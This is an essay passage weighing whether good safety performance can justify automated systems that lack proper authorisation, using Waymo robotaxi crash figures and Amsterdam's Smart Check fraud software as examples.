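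None of these figures settles whether Waymo's service is legitimate. The company has official permission. The state's utilities commission, CPUC (2026), approved one of its filings in August, more than six months after Waymo submitted it, and the DMV adopted stricter rules for autonomous vehicles in April. But eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars hit animals in San Francisco, Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether autonomous cars may operate in their communities. Her proposal is about who should decide, and even a perfect crash record wouldn't settle that.

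Good performance also cannot make earlier unauthorized use legitimate. Ten years of excellent results might persuade a council to approve the city's screening software, and the council would be right to consider them. But the approval would apply from then on, and the officials who had already used the software without permission would still have had no right to do so.

### The case for exchange

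The best argument for exchange is that delay also hurts people. Waymo's figures imply 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars. If a longer consultation kept the cars off the road for 10 million miles that people then drove themselves, it would lead to about

10 × (3.77 − 0.67) = 31

additional injury crashes. The victims never agreed to human driving either. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, makes a similar complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

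Refusing every exchange would also be absurd. If a city had software that reliably warned residents of floods, and discovered that the council had approved it at a meeting one member short of a quorum, nobody sensible would switch it off until the council could vote again. No procedure is perfect, and if no benefit could ever outweigh a procedural fault, any fault, however minor, would be enough to rule out a system.

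### The case against exchange

Opponents can accept the flood example and still point out that someone must decide how much robustness makes up for a missing vote, and that person needs the authority to decide it. More robustness can't supply that authority, because the dispute is about how much robustness should count. The flood warnings avoid this problem mainly because the council would obviously approve them and can do so at its next meeting. Amsterdam couldn't have assumed approval for Smart Check, because the benefit recipients had already advised against it.

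The gains and losses may also fall on different people. A passenger who values a cheap ride can accept the risk of a fragile robotaxi for herself, but she can't accept it for a construction worker on the freeway. Similarly, taxpayers may gain from robust fraud detection while the applicants lose their say. An average hides this difference, and a popular vote can hide it too if few people are at risk.

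On balance, trading robustness against legitimacy seems reasonable once a system has reached a minimum level of both. The city could then fairly accept slightly less robustness for clearer explanations, or a shorter consultation for an earlier launch, provided someone with the authority to decide makes the choice. If a system falls below the minimum on one, a high score on the other doesn't help. This applies both to a well-tested program that nobody authorised and to a popular one that breaks when a tenant mistypes her rent.

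A floor set too high could keep out a robotaxi that would have saved lives, and the exact level is as much a judgement as any weight. The city should at least choose the floor before it sees the scores, because officials who already know that their preferred system scores 0.3 for legitimacy could decide that 0.25 is enough.
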